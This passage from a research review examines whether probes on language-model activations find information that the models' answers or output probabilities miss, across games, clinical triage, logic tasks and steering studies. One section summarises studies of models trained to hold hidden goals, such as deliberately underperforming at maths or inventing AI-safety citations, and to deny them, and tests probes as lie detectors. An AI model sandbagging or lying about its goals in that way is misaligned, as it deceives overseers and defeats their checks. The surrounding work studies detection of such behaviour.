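After reasoning, the model's actions matched the decoded belief more closely, although the belief had become less precise. Okcu and colleagues conclude that the closer match did not simply come from a more precise estimate of the state.

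The fall in R may come partly from the value function, g. The researchers fitted g to the same kind of actions that R evaluates, so R is also large when g explains those actions badly. On held-out states, g predicted 29.2% of actions before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four actions. They also fitted g separately before and after reasoning, so a difference of 0.1 may not mean the same thing in both conditions.

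Verbal reports avoid this problem. For 46 decisions, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, asked it about the four neighbouring cells, the key and the door, and recorded which action it preferred. The preferred action changed from optimal to suboptimal 161 times, and in 66 of these cases all six reports remained correct. However, the six facts don't determine the best route, so the model may have planned badly with correct information about its surroundings.

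The grid world also reversed the usual result from the games. In a comparison on 15 states, the model's reports about walls in neighbouring cells were all correct, while probes on the original activations were between 73% and 100% accurate, depending on the direction and whether the reading came before or after reasoning. A probe can therefore miss information that the model can report.

### Changing the reasoning or the activations

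Okcu and colleagues could easily change the model's action by changing its reasoning text. In one test, they combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from a second decision, which had ended in a different action, and then made the model answer. On average, the model gave the action from the second decision a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the action it had originally chosen for the prompt 0.13 to 0.17.

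A single added sentence could also change the model's answer. When the researchers added a claim that the model's second choice was the correct move, the model switched to it in every case where its eventual action had a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was 0.95 or higher. A neutral sentence changed the answer in 9.6% of cases.

Changing the activations had much less effect. The researchers edited activations at up to 12 tokens at the end of the reasoning, where a nonlinear readout could predict how decided the model was. Adding a direction associated with a particular action made the model switch to that action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of the same length. When they replaced the activations at all these tokens with those from a run that favoured another action, the model switched to that action in 20.8% of pairs at the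 best layer.

These results don't show that the model ignored the decoded state. The edits targeted the choice of action, not the position, key or door that the probes read. The activation edits also left the earlier reasoning in place, so the model could still attend to it. Okcu and colleagues conclude only that their edits did not reliably control the action.

### Missed clinical hazards

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, looked for a similar mismatch in medical triage. They gave 400 case descriptions and patient messages to Qwen 2.5 7B and asked it what should be done. Physicians had identified a hazard in 144 of them. A linear probe separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, but the model's answers flagged only 65 of the 144, or 45.1%.

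Basu and colleagues subtract the 45.1% from the probe's AUROC and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two figures measure different things. AUROC measures how well the probe ranks hazardous cases above benign ones across all alarm thresholds. The 45.1% is the share of hazards that one set of answers caught, and those answers also raised false alarms on 40 of the 256 benign cases.

Accuracy gives a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96.25% of cases correctly, while the model's answers were correct in 70.25%. Even if all 15 of the probe's errors were missed hazards, it still caught 129 of the 144 hazards, or 89.6%.

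The figure for the model's answers is probably too low. Basu and colleagues counted a hazard as flagged only if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor" or "emergency room". Their list missed advice to contact the patient's healthcare provider, a natural answer because the prompt presented each case as coming from a care coordinator. With a better list, 72.9% of hazards counted as flagged. The hazards also include 21 privacy problems, and a good answer to those may not mention a doctor or an emergency. The researchers did not test whether a lower threshold on the model's output probabilities would have caught more hazards.

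Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by intervening on the models. One was Steerling-8B, whose computation passes through a layer of named medical concepts that users can adjust. For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many separate features, and set the 20 features most associated with hazards to the levels typical of detected hazards. They also steered Qwen with the difference between its average activations on detected and missed hazards.

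| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
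| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

At best, steering left 60 of Qwen's 79 missed hazards uncorrected. At strength 1, it corrected as many answers as it made wrong, and so did steering along a random direction. Basu and colleagues report these results only for hazards, so strong steering may also have caused more false alarms on benign cases.

The failures are weak evidence about whether Qwen uses what the probe reads, because the researchers did not steer along the probe's direction. The cosine similarity between their steering vector and the direction separating hazardous from benign cases was 0.50, where 1 would mean the same direction. The result for the sparse autoencoder is also hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change. But changing random features had no effect either, and the experiment did not include an intervention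 known to work, so the changes may have been too weak.

### Could the probe be doing the inference?

The activations might contain only the information needed to work out an answer, which the probe has learned from labelled examples how to combine. In that case, the model never computed the answer, so it did not ignore it when it acted.

Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor on the raw game information, including the candidate strategies or payoff tables, and it identified the opponent's type no better than chance. For Llama, this is evidence that the probe did not work out the type by itself. The task requires nonlinear computation, which a linear probe can't do, so the model must have done at least part of that computation.

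The researchers also measured how much the activations would shorten a message that communicates the opponent's type in each game. This method penalises a probe that needs many examples before it becomes accurate. Activations from early layers did not shorten the message. Activations from the best layer shortened it by a factor of 1.85 for Llama, 1.82 for Qwen3 and 1.20 for gpt-oss.

This is good evidence that the models transform the raw information into something closer to the answer. But a transformer computes many nonlinear combinations of its input, and a probe could still assemble the answer from several of them. A nonlinear predictor trained on the raw inputs, or a probe on a network with random weights, would help to show how much of the answer the probe computes itself.

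The objection applies more strongly to the payoff result. That result relies on the opponent's strategy, which the predictor without activations could estimate almost as well as the probe could. The gain in 95% of games therefore shows that the models played worse than the information in their prompts allowed, but it does not show that they had worked out the opponent's strategy and then failed to act on it.

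Sobotka and colleagues reply that a linear probe recovers only information that later components of the model can read directly. If the model doesn't use that information, they count this as a failure to turn available information into action, whatever the cause. But a component can read the information only if training has given it suitable weights. The probe learned its weights from thousands of labelled games, and the model may never have been trained on such data.

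The verbal reports are better evidence of a gap, because the model produces the estimate without a probe. The three models would also have earned higher payoffs by best-responding to the reports. The main weakness is that each report comes from a separate run, so the model may have worked out the opponent's strategy only when asked.

In the grid world, the model's position is visible in the prompt, so a position probe only needs to recover it rather than infer it. In a separate experiment with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues trained the value function to predict optimal actions instead of the model's own, and its accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. The value function compares activations recorded in the states that each action leads to, whereas the model has only the activations for its current state when it chooses. The higher accuracy therefore does not show that the model had the best action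 available and did something else.

The objection is strongest for the clinical study. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.96 at the earliest layer, using activations averaged over the whole input. The model has done little processing by then, so the probe probably separates hazardous from benign cases largely by their vocabulary. It could also be detecting the source of the text, since a physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only the source would have an AUROC of 0.83.

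The source of the cases can't explain the whole result. There are 36,864 pairs of a hazardous and a benign case, and the probe's AUROC of 0.982 means it ranked about 680 of them wrongly. Even if all these errors were among the 8,976 pairs in which the physician wrote both cases, the AUROC within that group would still be about 0.92. But Basu and colleagues did not compare the probe with a classifier trained on the text alone. If a classifier using word counts did equally well, the probe's accuracy would not be evidence that Qwen had recognised the hazards it failed to flag.

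## How often is the "hidden" knowledge already in the model's output probabilities?

A written answer contains less information than the probabilities behind it. A model that picks its most probable answer will write YES whether it gives YES a probability of 51% or 99%. So when a probe detects a fact that the answer doesn't reflect, the fact may still be visible in the output probabilities, and anyone with access to them could find it without a probe. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) measures how much of the gap between probe and answer this loss of information explains.

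### A model that answers YES every time

The researchers showed models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. They used 30 logical structures, each written out in 20 subject areas. Half of the 1,200 trials had the valid conclusion, and the other half had an invalid one that differed from it by a single edit, usually a reversed negation.

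Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, answered YES 1,200 times, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A linear probe, always tested on a structure missing from its training data, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964. Ranking the same trials by the model's logit margin between YES and NO gave an AUROC of 0.887 and required no training or access to the activations.

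Some of the probe's success comes from the conclusions alone. When the researchers removed the premises from the prompt, a probe still scored 0.817, probably because many of the edited conclusions sound implausible. But the model had used the premises for at least the 46 invalid conclusions that only swapped who did what to whom, since a probe scored 0.592 on these without the premises and 0.915 with them.

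### A good ranking with a bad threshold

If every margin is above zero, the model always answers YES, however well the margins rank the conclusions. Here is an example with made-up margins:

| Conclusion | Margin | Answer with threshold 0 | Answer with threshold 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 4.1 | YES | YES |
| Valid | 3.6 | YES | YES |
| Invalid | 3.1 | YES (wrong) | YES (wrong) |
| Valid | 2.7 | YES | YES |
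| Invalid | 2.2 | YES (wrong) | NO |
| Invalid | 1.8 | YES (wrong) | NO |

The valid conclusion has the higher margin in eight of the nine valid-invalid pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89. With the threshold at zero, three of the six answers are right. Moving it to 2.5 makes five right, without changing the order of the margins.

In the real data, all 1,200 margins were positive, and their average was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures, tested it on the thirtieth, and repeated this with each structure held out. The fitted threshold was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. With this threshold, the rule answers YES only when the model assigns YES more than about 19 times the probability of NO.

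If the margins of valid and invalid conclusions follow bell curves of equal width, the highest accuracy possible with an AUROC of 0.887 is about 80%, so no other threshold could do much better with this ranking. The probe classified 89.8% of trials correctly, so the new threshold closed 31 points of the 40-point accuracy gap between the model's answers and the probe.

Choosing the threshold takes some knowledge of the task. Setting it at the median margin also gave 81.0% accuracy and needed no labelled examples, but this relies on knowing that half the conclusions are valid. Thresholds fitted to one prompt wording gave 63% to 83% accuracy on other wordings.

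Four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as the new threshold. They moved the average margin almost to zero and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the AUROC rose only from 0.880 to 0.893. The researchers also varied the wording, the answer words and the order of the options for five models. Across 90 such combinations, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from zero (rank correlation −0.93), and the AUROC changed much less. This kind of fixed preference might also explain some of the missed clinical hazards and, given Llama's preference for the letter A, some of the poor play in the strategic games.

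Before instruction tuning, Qwen3-0.6B already answered YES nearly every time, and its margin had an AUROC of 0.91. The preference for YES therefore did not come from training the model to please its users.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might carry no information about a fact. The AUROCs of the margin and the probe tell them apart:

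| Case | Margin AUROC | Probe AUROC | What should repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A new threshold, or a prompt that shifts the margins |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Only a method with access to the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither, because there is no verdict to recover |

Qwen3-0.6B is mostly miscalibrated on the logic task. The probe's lead of 0.076 over the margin suggests that a little of the information is also missing from its output probabilities. This lead shrank to 0.010 in the 4B version and 0.008 in the 8B version.

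In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked models that process images whether a certain object was in a picture. The scores for "Yes" and "No" mostly contained information that affects the answer, such as how noisy the picture was. With the scores of more tokens, a probe could also recover properties the question hadn't mentioned, such as the material of a sphere. Knowledge that seems hidden because it is missing from the "Yes" and "No" scores may therefore still be elsewhere in the output.

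Some failures don't fit the table. When Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with the letters A and B, the 4B model's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 in one version of the prompt, meaning it ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. No threshold can correct this, although reversing all the answers would. The 8B model had a simpler problem, which was that its reply contained neither YES nor NO in 113 of 1,200 trials.

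The researchers used a maze task to check that their method could also produce the result "absent". An ant starts at the origin of a grid and makes a series of moves, and the model has to judge whether a given position is the ant's end point. Every false position is the true end point of another path with the same number of moves, so the position alone does not show whether it is true or false. A probe given only the position scored exactly 0.500.

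Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581. These scores are about what one would expect if the model hadn't worked out where the ant was, but a low score from a linear probe can't prove that it hadn't.

On paths of two or three moves, the margin scored 0.587 and the probe 0.704. The margin's advantage over guessing was 43% of the probe's (0.087 against 0.204), compared with 83% in the logic task (0.387 against 0.464). A new threshold would therefore recover much less of the information the probe detected, so this result fits the threshold account less well.

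An "absent" result also applies only to what the model has computed by the time it answers. In the logic task, letting Qwen3-0.6B reason before answering raised its accuracy to 90.2%, well above what a new threshold achieved. The extra text probably let it do more of the inference.

### When the model writes its own answer

Many studies of hidden knowledge let the model write freely and then train a probe to predict whether the answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues also did this, asking models to write the conclusion themselves. The probes seemed to work, but so did a classifier given only ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it looked complete. For the 4B model, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe 0.818 when two other language models judged correctness strictly. The models often failed by writing fragments or half-finished conclusions, which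 are easy to spot from the text alone.

The labelling method also mattered. When answers counted as correct if they contained the right keywords, the probe scored 0.856 and the visible features scored 0.870. Keyword labels depend partly on what an answer looks like, so anything that tracks its appearance will predict them.

### Earlier claims that models know more than they show

Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, compared probe readings with answers to direct questions in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They tested the idea that a model "lies" when its probe reading is right and its answer is wrong. If so, the probe should often be confidently right while the model is confidently wrong. This was common in only one of three datasets, CREAK, where the probes also made many errors. In the other two, the probe or the model was usually uncertain when they disagreed.

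The threshold account could explain the CREAK result. The models had to judge statements true or false, and GPT-J was right 50.4% of the time and the probe 71.0%. A strong preference for one of the two words would produce accuracy near 50%. But this is only a guess, because accuracy doesn't show how well the output probabilities ranked the statements. The account can't explain the difference on SciQ, a set of science questions where GPT-J scored 84.1% and the probe 88.6%. There the model chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, which changed with each question, so it couldn't favour one label.

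In a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper (2023) attributed the probes' advantage to training, since the probes had learned from many labelled examples and the models answered without any. When the researchers trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, and lost by 1.7 on the third dataset, BoolQ. Training both makes the comparison fairer, but it changed the model, so the result doesn't show that the original output probabilities contained the information.

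Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. The probes read the activations at the words that give the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about Connecticut's capital. The table compares the AUROC of these probes with that of the best score from the model's outputs. The output scores include the probability the model gives when asked whether its answer is true.

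| Model and dataset | Best output score | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, trivia | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B, gender-bias sentences | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, trivia | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3 8B, gender-bias sentences | 0.63 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, mathematics | 0.89 | 0.95 |

A single misplaced threshold can't explain these differences, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. But the probes may have learned something specific to each dataset, since they rarely did better than the output scores when Orgad and colleagues tested them on other datasets. Visible features of the answers could also have helped the probes, as in the free-writing experiment by Villuri and colleagues. And a probe can detect that an answer is wrong without any information about which answer is right.

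A second experiment by Orgad and colleagues addresses this last objection. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. Accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points on some groups of questions, including those where Mistral usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one. Adding a constant to all 30 scores wouldn't change which answer scores highest, so the threshold account doesn't apply here either. However, they didn't compare the probe's choice with the answer the model gave the highest probability, only with the model's default answer, a random answer and the most frequent answer.

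*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) compares scores based on a model's activations with scores based on its output probabilities. It pairs correct and incorrect answers to the same question, and defines knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. A model has hidden knowledge if a score based on its activations does better on this measure than every score based on its output probabilities.

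One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that Gemma 2 9B tends to confuse with a BMW engine of the same name. Two correct and four incorrect answers give eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Ranking answers by the probability of generating them puts the correct answer higher in three pairs. Ranking them by asking the model whether each is correct does so in five, and the probe does so in all eight. But a probe can have a threshold problem too. Its highest score here, for "Volvo Buses", is only 0.465, so a threshold of 0.5 would reject every answer, including the two correct ones.

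Gekhman and colleagues tested three models on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. On average, the probe scored 40% higher than the best output score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B. The measure only compares answers to the same question, so giving each question its own offset would not change the result. This is the clearest result that the threshold account does not explain. Llama's smaller gap does fit the broader claim that output probabilities contain most of what a probe can find, since asking Llama whether an answer is correct recovered much of that information.

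In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. A simple preference for likely answers can't explain this, but the probe might have learned what correct answers look like. Its correct training examples matched the database entry exactly, while the incorrect ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unusual text more common. Training a classifier on the answer text alone would show how much this contributed.

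The practical gain was small. Choosing among the 1,000 samples by probability raised accuracy from 21.2% to 22.3%, and choosing with the probe raised it to 23.7%.

Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, explain the gap differently. They found that the activations represent the correct answer and the model's prediction in different subspaces, and they narrowed the gap by aligning the two during inference. In Villuri and colleagues' terms, this would be concealment. The two explanations could hold for different tasks. Villuri and colleagues studied synthetic problems in English and models with at most 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show how much of the gap comes from a misplaced threshold on ordinary questions or in larger models.

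### Probes against output probabilities in other tasks

Other recent comparisons are mixed. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a probe predicted whether DiffuCoder's code was correct, with an AUROC of 0.842 on only 19 problems. The uncertainty in the model's output did almost as well, at 0.838. For Qwen2.5-Coder, output uncertainty did slightly better than the probe, at 0.703 against 0.677. In *Confidence Without Cause* (2026), a probe predicted whether a model was sensitive to shortcuts in physics problems. It beat output uncertainty by 0.033, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

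A probe can also beat the output probabilities by picking up on how hard the question is. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), adding activations to output probabilities raised the AUROC for predicting correct answers by 0.153. When the baseline also included simple features of the question, the gain was only 0.053, with a confidence interval that included zero. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether the information is specific to the model by training a second classifier on another model's activations. Where the models disagreed, the classifier trained on a model's own activations did about 5% better on factual questions and no better on mathematics.

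The probe's lead is much larger when the model has only begun to reason. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that after eight tokens of reasoning, a probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC more than 0.21 above the best baseline, which combined output uncertainty with length. But at that point the output probabilities are for the next token of the reasoning rather than the final answer, so there is no answer margin to compare with the probe.

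Some new claims of a gap rest on verbal reports. In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify what kind of outside help a request needs, such as a search or a booking. The probes chose the right one of eight classes in 92.5% to 94.8% of cases, and the models did much worse when asked to classify the same requests. But the probes had learned from 1,600 labelled requests, while the models saw four examples. The comparison also does not show whether the models' output probabilities favoured the right class more than their answers suggest.

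## Can a model act on information that probes fail to find?

A low probe score can mean that the information is missing from the activations, or that it is there in a form the probe can't read. In the second case, the model could act on information that researchers had looked for and missed. A small network built to test this idea does so. There is little evidence that ordinary language models do the same, and much less than there is that they leave decodable information unused. In most of the studies that seem to show it, the probes targeted something other than the information that drove the behaviour.

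### Why a probe can miss information

The probe may be reading the wrong layer or token. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "Paris is the capital of" and applied a linear readout to each layer. For all five kinds of prompt, the readout never found the right answer in layers 0 to 15. The answers appeared between layers 18 and 24, so someone who looked only at the middle layers might have concluded that the model didn't know them.

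The information may also be encoded nonlinearly, or spread over several tokens that each hold too little of it to be useful alone.

The other reasons concern the probe's training data. Researchers can only train a probe for a concept they have thought to label. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained a model to steer questions about renting graphics processors towards Bird Labs, a fictional cloud provider. An auditor who didn't know this would be unlikely to think of training a Bird Labs probe. Even if researchers think of the right concept, a probe can't learn to read a fact that never varies in its training examples. For example, it can't learn to read the user's gender if every user in the training conversations is a man. If the fact always varies together with another one (perfect aliasing), the probe may learn the other one instead.

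### A fact stored as a product

Suppose an activation contains two random signs, a and b, each +1 or −1. The fact s is their product, so it is +1 when the signs match and −1 otherwise.

| a | b | s = ab | a + b | \|a + b\| − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −2 | +1 |

A linear probe scores each row as w₁a + w₂b plus an offset. Without the offset, the two rows where s is +1 score w₁ + w₂ and −(w₁ + w₂), and the other two score w₁ − w₂ and −(w₁ − w₂). Both pairs of scores are centred on zero, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. Logistic regression sets both weights to zero, which gives 50% accuracy. Hand-chosen weights and an offset can get three of the four rows right by predicting +1 only for the first row, but the AUROC would still be 0.5.

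A network with two hidden units reads s perfectly. The units compute max(0, a + b) and max(0, −a − b), and their sum minus 1 is the last column of the table. An MLP inside a language model could do this. A nonlinear probe could too, so its success wouldn't show that the model itself computes s.

The two signs could also be in different tokens' activations. Attention sets how much one token takes from another by multiplying numbers computed from their activations, so the result can depend on ab. Before that step, even the most flexible probe on either token alone would predict ab no better than chance.

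### Does a model have to store information linearly to use it?

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue that the design of transformers forces them to store much of their information in linear form. When attention copies information from one token to another, it multiplies the activation by fixed matrices. To predict the next token, the model multiplies its last activation by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token.

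Suppose a model multiplies an activation h by a matrix W, and a weighted sum of the outputs, φ·(Wh), gives the value of a fact in every context. This sum equals w·h, where w = Wᵀφ, so a linear probe with weights w can read the fact directly from h.

The algebra is right, but the argument assumes most of its conclusion. It shows only that facts available in linear form after the matrix is applied were also available in linear form before.

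An MLP also starts by multiplying the activation by a matrix. In the example, this step computes a + b, which a linear probe could read too. The fact s appears only after the nonlinear step. If the MLP then writes s into the residual stream, a linear probe on a later layer will find it. In that case, the earlier probe failed only because it was applied before the MLP had computed s.

But the model doesn't have to store s = ab anywhere. Suppose it should answer YES when abc is +1, where c is a third random sign. An MLP can compute this directly from a + b + c, because abc is +1 when the sum is 3 or −1, and −1 when the sum is 1 or −3. Flipping s while c stays the same always flips the answer, so the answer depends on s. Yet a linear probe for s has an AUROC of 0.5, even if its input includes a, b, c and the answer.

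The architectural argument is strongest at the last layer. Apart from a normalisation step, the YES and NO scores are linear functions of the last activation, so a linear probe there can recover the answer. But the answer is already visible in the output, and the argument doesn't guarantee that a probe can find the facts that led to that answer.

Saurez and colleagues also tested a network with a nonlinear final step. They trained a two-layer transformer to do division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of its unembedding matrix. The network got about 95% of validation problems right, while a linear probe on the same activations got about 20%. Guessing would give about 1%, so the probe found some of the information the MLP used but missed most of it. In some other training runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded.

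This is the clearest case of a model using information that a linear probe mostly misses, but it is artificial because ordinary language models have a linear final step. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their argument may not cover information used through nonlinear gating, such as when attention determines which tokens the model reads.

### Steering without a readable answer

In an ordinary language model, good performance isn't enough to show that a failed probe missed something. In the three-hop games, for example, the models chose well even though probes could hardly identify the opponent's type. The models may not have needed to know the type.

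In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared probing with steering, using function vectors. Adding a function vector to a prompt's activation can make a model perform a task, such as naming a country's capital, without seeing any examples. To get each vector, Nadaf averaged the last-token activations over 15 prompts that contained solved examples of the task, and subtracted the average over 15 prompts without examples. Nadaf tested 12 tasks on each of six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of 72 cases.

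Nadaf then tried to decode the correct answers from activations without steering, using three decoders. The logit lens, the simplest, applies the model's own unembedding matrix to an earlier layer. The second was a tuned lens, which rescales and shifts each number in the activation before applying the same matrix. The third was a small nonlinear network trained as a probe. A lens counted as successful if the right token was among its ten highest-scoring tokens in more than 10% of examples at the best layer. The nonlinear probe had to meet a similar threshold and pass a further control.

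| Simplest decoder that found the answer | Cases |
|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 |
| Tuned lens | 1 |
| Nonlinear probe | 5 |
| None | 5 |

Steering worked in all five cases where no decoder succeeded, with accuracies between 44% and 90%. It also worked in four of the five cases that needed the nonlinear probe. The exception was capitalising words in the base version of Mistral, where steering reached only 6%.

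The control was a version of Hewitt and Liang's random-label test. Nadaf trained an identical probe on the same activations after giving each input a random answer from the task's answer set. The real probe counted as successful only if it beat the control by at least 5 percentage points. Without this rule, the probe would have seemed to find the colours of objects in all six models, with scores between 82% and 88%, but the control probes scored between 88% and 99%. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe can list nearly all of them in its top ten without using the activation.

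It was right to reject these successes based on the control, but three of the five undecodable cases use the same colour task. We can't tell from a top-ten score whether the nonlinear probe could read the colours, so its failure there is weak evidence.

A fourth case, finding synonyms, has another problem. The test words never appeared in the probe's training data, so their synonyms may be missing from its training answers too. Missing answers probably explain why the nonlinear probe found none of the capitals in the base version of Gemma, although the logit lens found 93% of them. That leaves one case, naming a word's first letter in the base version of Llama, where the probe scored 33% and its control 31%.

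The five cases that needed the nonlinear probe don't prove that the information is encoded nonlinearly, because Nadaf didn't train an ordinary linear probe, and neither lens can learn a new direction the way such a probe can.

The larger difficulty is that the decoders were used to look for answers, while function vectors carry tasks rather than facts about the world. The vector for capitals contains something like "name the capital", and the later layers then compute "Paris". When Nadaf translated the function vectors into tokens, the results were mostly fragments such as "deo" and "aber", and on average at most 3.5% of them matched any correct answer. If "Paris" isn't readable before steering, the model may not have computed it yet. A fairer test would be whether a probe can identify the model's current task from a steered activation. That might be easy, because a function vector is itself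 a difference between two averages, a common way to build a linear probe.

Nadaf also applied the logit lens to steered activations. For capitals in the base version of Llama, the lens recovered the answer in at most 7.8% of examples at any layer, although the reported steering accuracy was 88%. This gap probably comes from the scoring rather than from a hidden answer, because at the last layer the logit lens just gives the model's own next-token scores. Steering counted as correct if the capital appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens was scored only on the next token.

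Billa's results suggest the opposite for vectors that push a model towards a particular answer. Across 24 pairs of concepts, the logit lens's best accuracy predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Steering had little effect on concepts that the lens could barely read, such as whether a number is odd or even. The two studies are compatible because a vector for "Paris" has to push the output towards "Paris", while later layers can compute the answer from a vector for "name the capital".

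### Probes for hidden goals

Better evidence would come from a model that is known to act on a hidden fact. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) made 13 such models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some treat the user as a woman or as a man, some invent citations when asked about AI safety, and some deliberately do badly at maths questions in English. All of them deny this when asked.

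To make each model with a hidden behaviour, the researchers wrote a system prompt describing the behaviour and recorded the original model's reasoning and answers under that prompt. Another model made small edits to these records. The researchers then removed the prompt and trained the original model on the edited reasoning and answers.

The researchers then tested whether the hidden fact influenced behaviour on new kinds of task. One task was to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. A model trained to believe that the user was a woman wrote "allée", the feminine form. On average, the Qwen 3.5 models acted in 60% of such cases on the gender they had been trained to assume, and the Qwen 3.6 models did so in 78%. The models that underperformed at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

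Cooney and colleagues tested two activation probes on the models' denials. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed; guessing gives 0.5. The probes' median scores were 0.85 and 0.81 on models prompted to lie, but fell to 0.52 and 0.65 on the trained models. The AUROC was 0.75 for both probes, so part of the drop came from badly placed thresholds.

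These probes were meant to detect lying, not the hidden fact, so they could fail to recognise a denial as a lie even when the user's gender was perfectly readable. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) reports strong internal signals for "female" in an earlier model of this kind while the model denied knowing the user's gender. The paper argues that a model has to represent a secret internally to use it, so researchers should be able to extract it. The premise is plausible, but the product of signs shows that the conclusion doesn't follow for every method of extraction.

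*Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. On a secret-keeping task called Taboo, the trained model found the secret 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing interpretability method. The prompts asked the models for their secrets directly, and the models gave harmless replies that may not have needed the secret. The low scores could therefore mean either that both methods missed a secret in the activations or that the activations did not contain it.

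Hollinsworth and colleagues later got much better results on seven of the models from Cooney and colleagues, plus their own Bird Labs model. They trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, about half of which contain a false statement, typically one that contradicts earlier text. Their most flexible probe reads six layers and all the tokens of the last exchange. They tested it on separating a model's false denials of its own goal from its true denials of goals it didn't have. The probe's AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, and 0.81 and 0.83 for the two models with a belief about the user's gender. The earlier probes had therefore probably missed information that the models contained. But the models' own output probabilities did about as well as the probe. When the researchers asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No",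 the median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

The exception was the model that underperforms at maths, for which the probe's AUROC was only 0.63. This is the best candidate for a hidden goal that drives behaviour but that a good probe fails to detect. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe is working correctly, and that the model may not believe it has the goal when someone only asks about it. Once the conversation included an example of the hidden behaviour, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

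This explanation has a weakness. The researchers kept only the false denials that a monitor reading the model's reasoning had flagged as lies, which suggests that the goal came up in that reasoning. They then removed the reasoning before reading the activations. The model may have recalled the goal only in the removed text, in which case the goal was missing from the activations the probe read.

To settle this, researchers would have to probe the model while it is getting maths questions wrong on purpose, and train the probe to read the decision to underperform. They couldn't just compare English questions with French ones, because a probe could succeed by detecting the language. If both linear and nonlinear probes failed in a properly controlled test, that would be an example of a language model acting on information that probes can't find.

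## Can steering show that a probe reads what the model uses?

Barez and colleagues describe steering as a causality test for probes. If the model uses what a probe reads, moving an activation along the probe's direction should change the model's behaviour. But the steering results in earlier sections were often hard to interpret. Basu and colleagues steered their medical model along a different direction from the one their probe read. Jayabahu added the same vector on every trial, which may only have made one answer more likely. A stricter procedure avoids most of these problems.

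### Running the test

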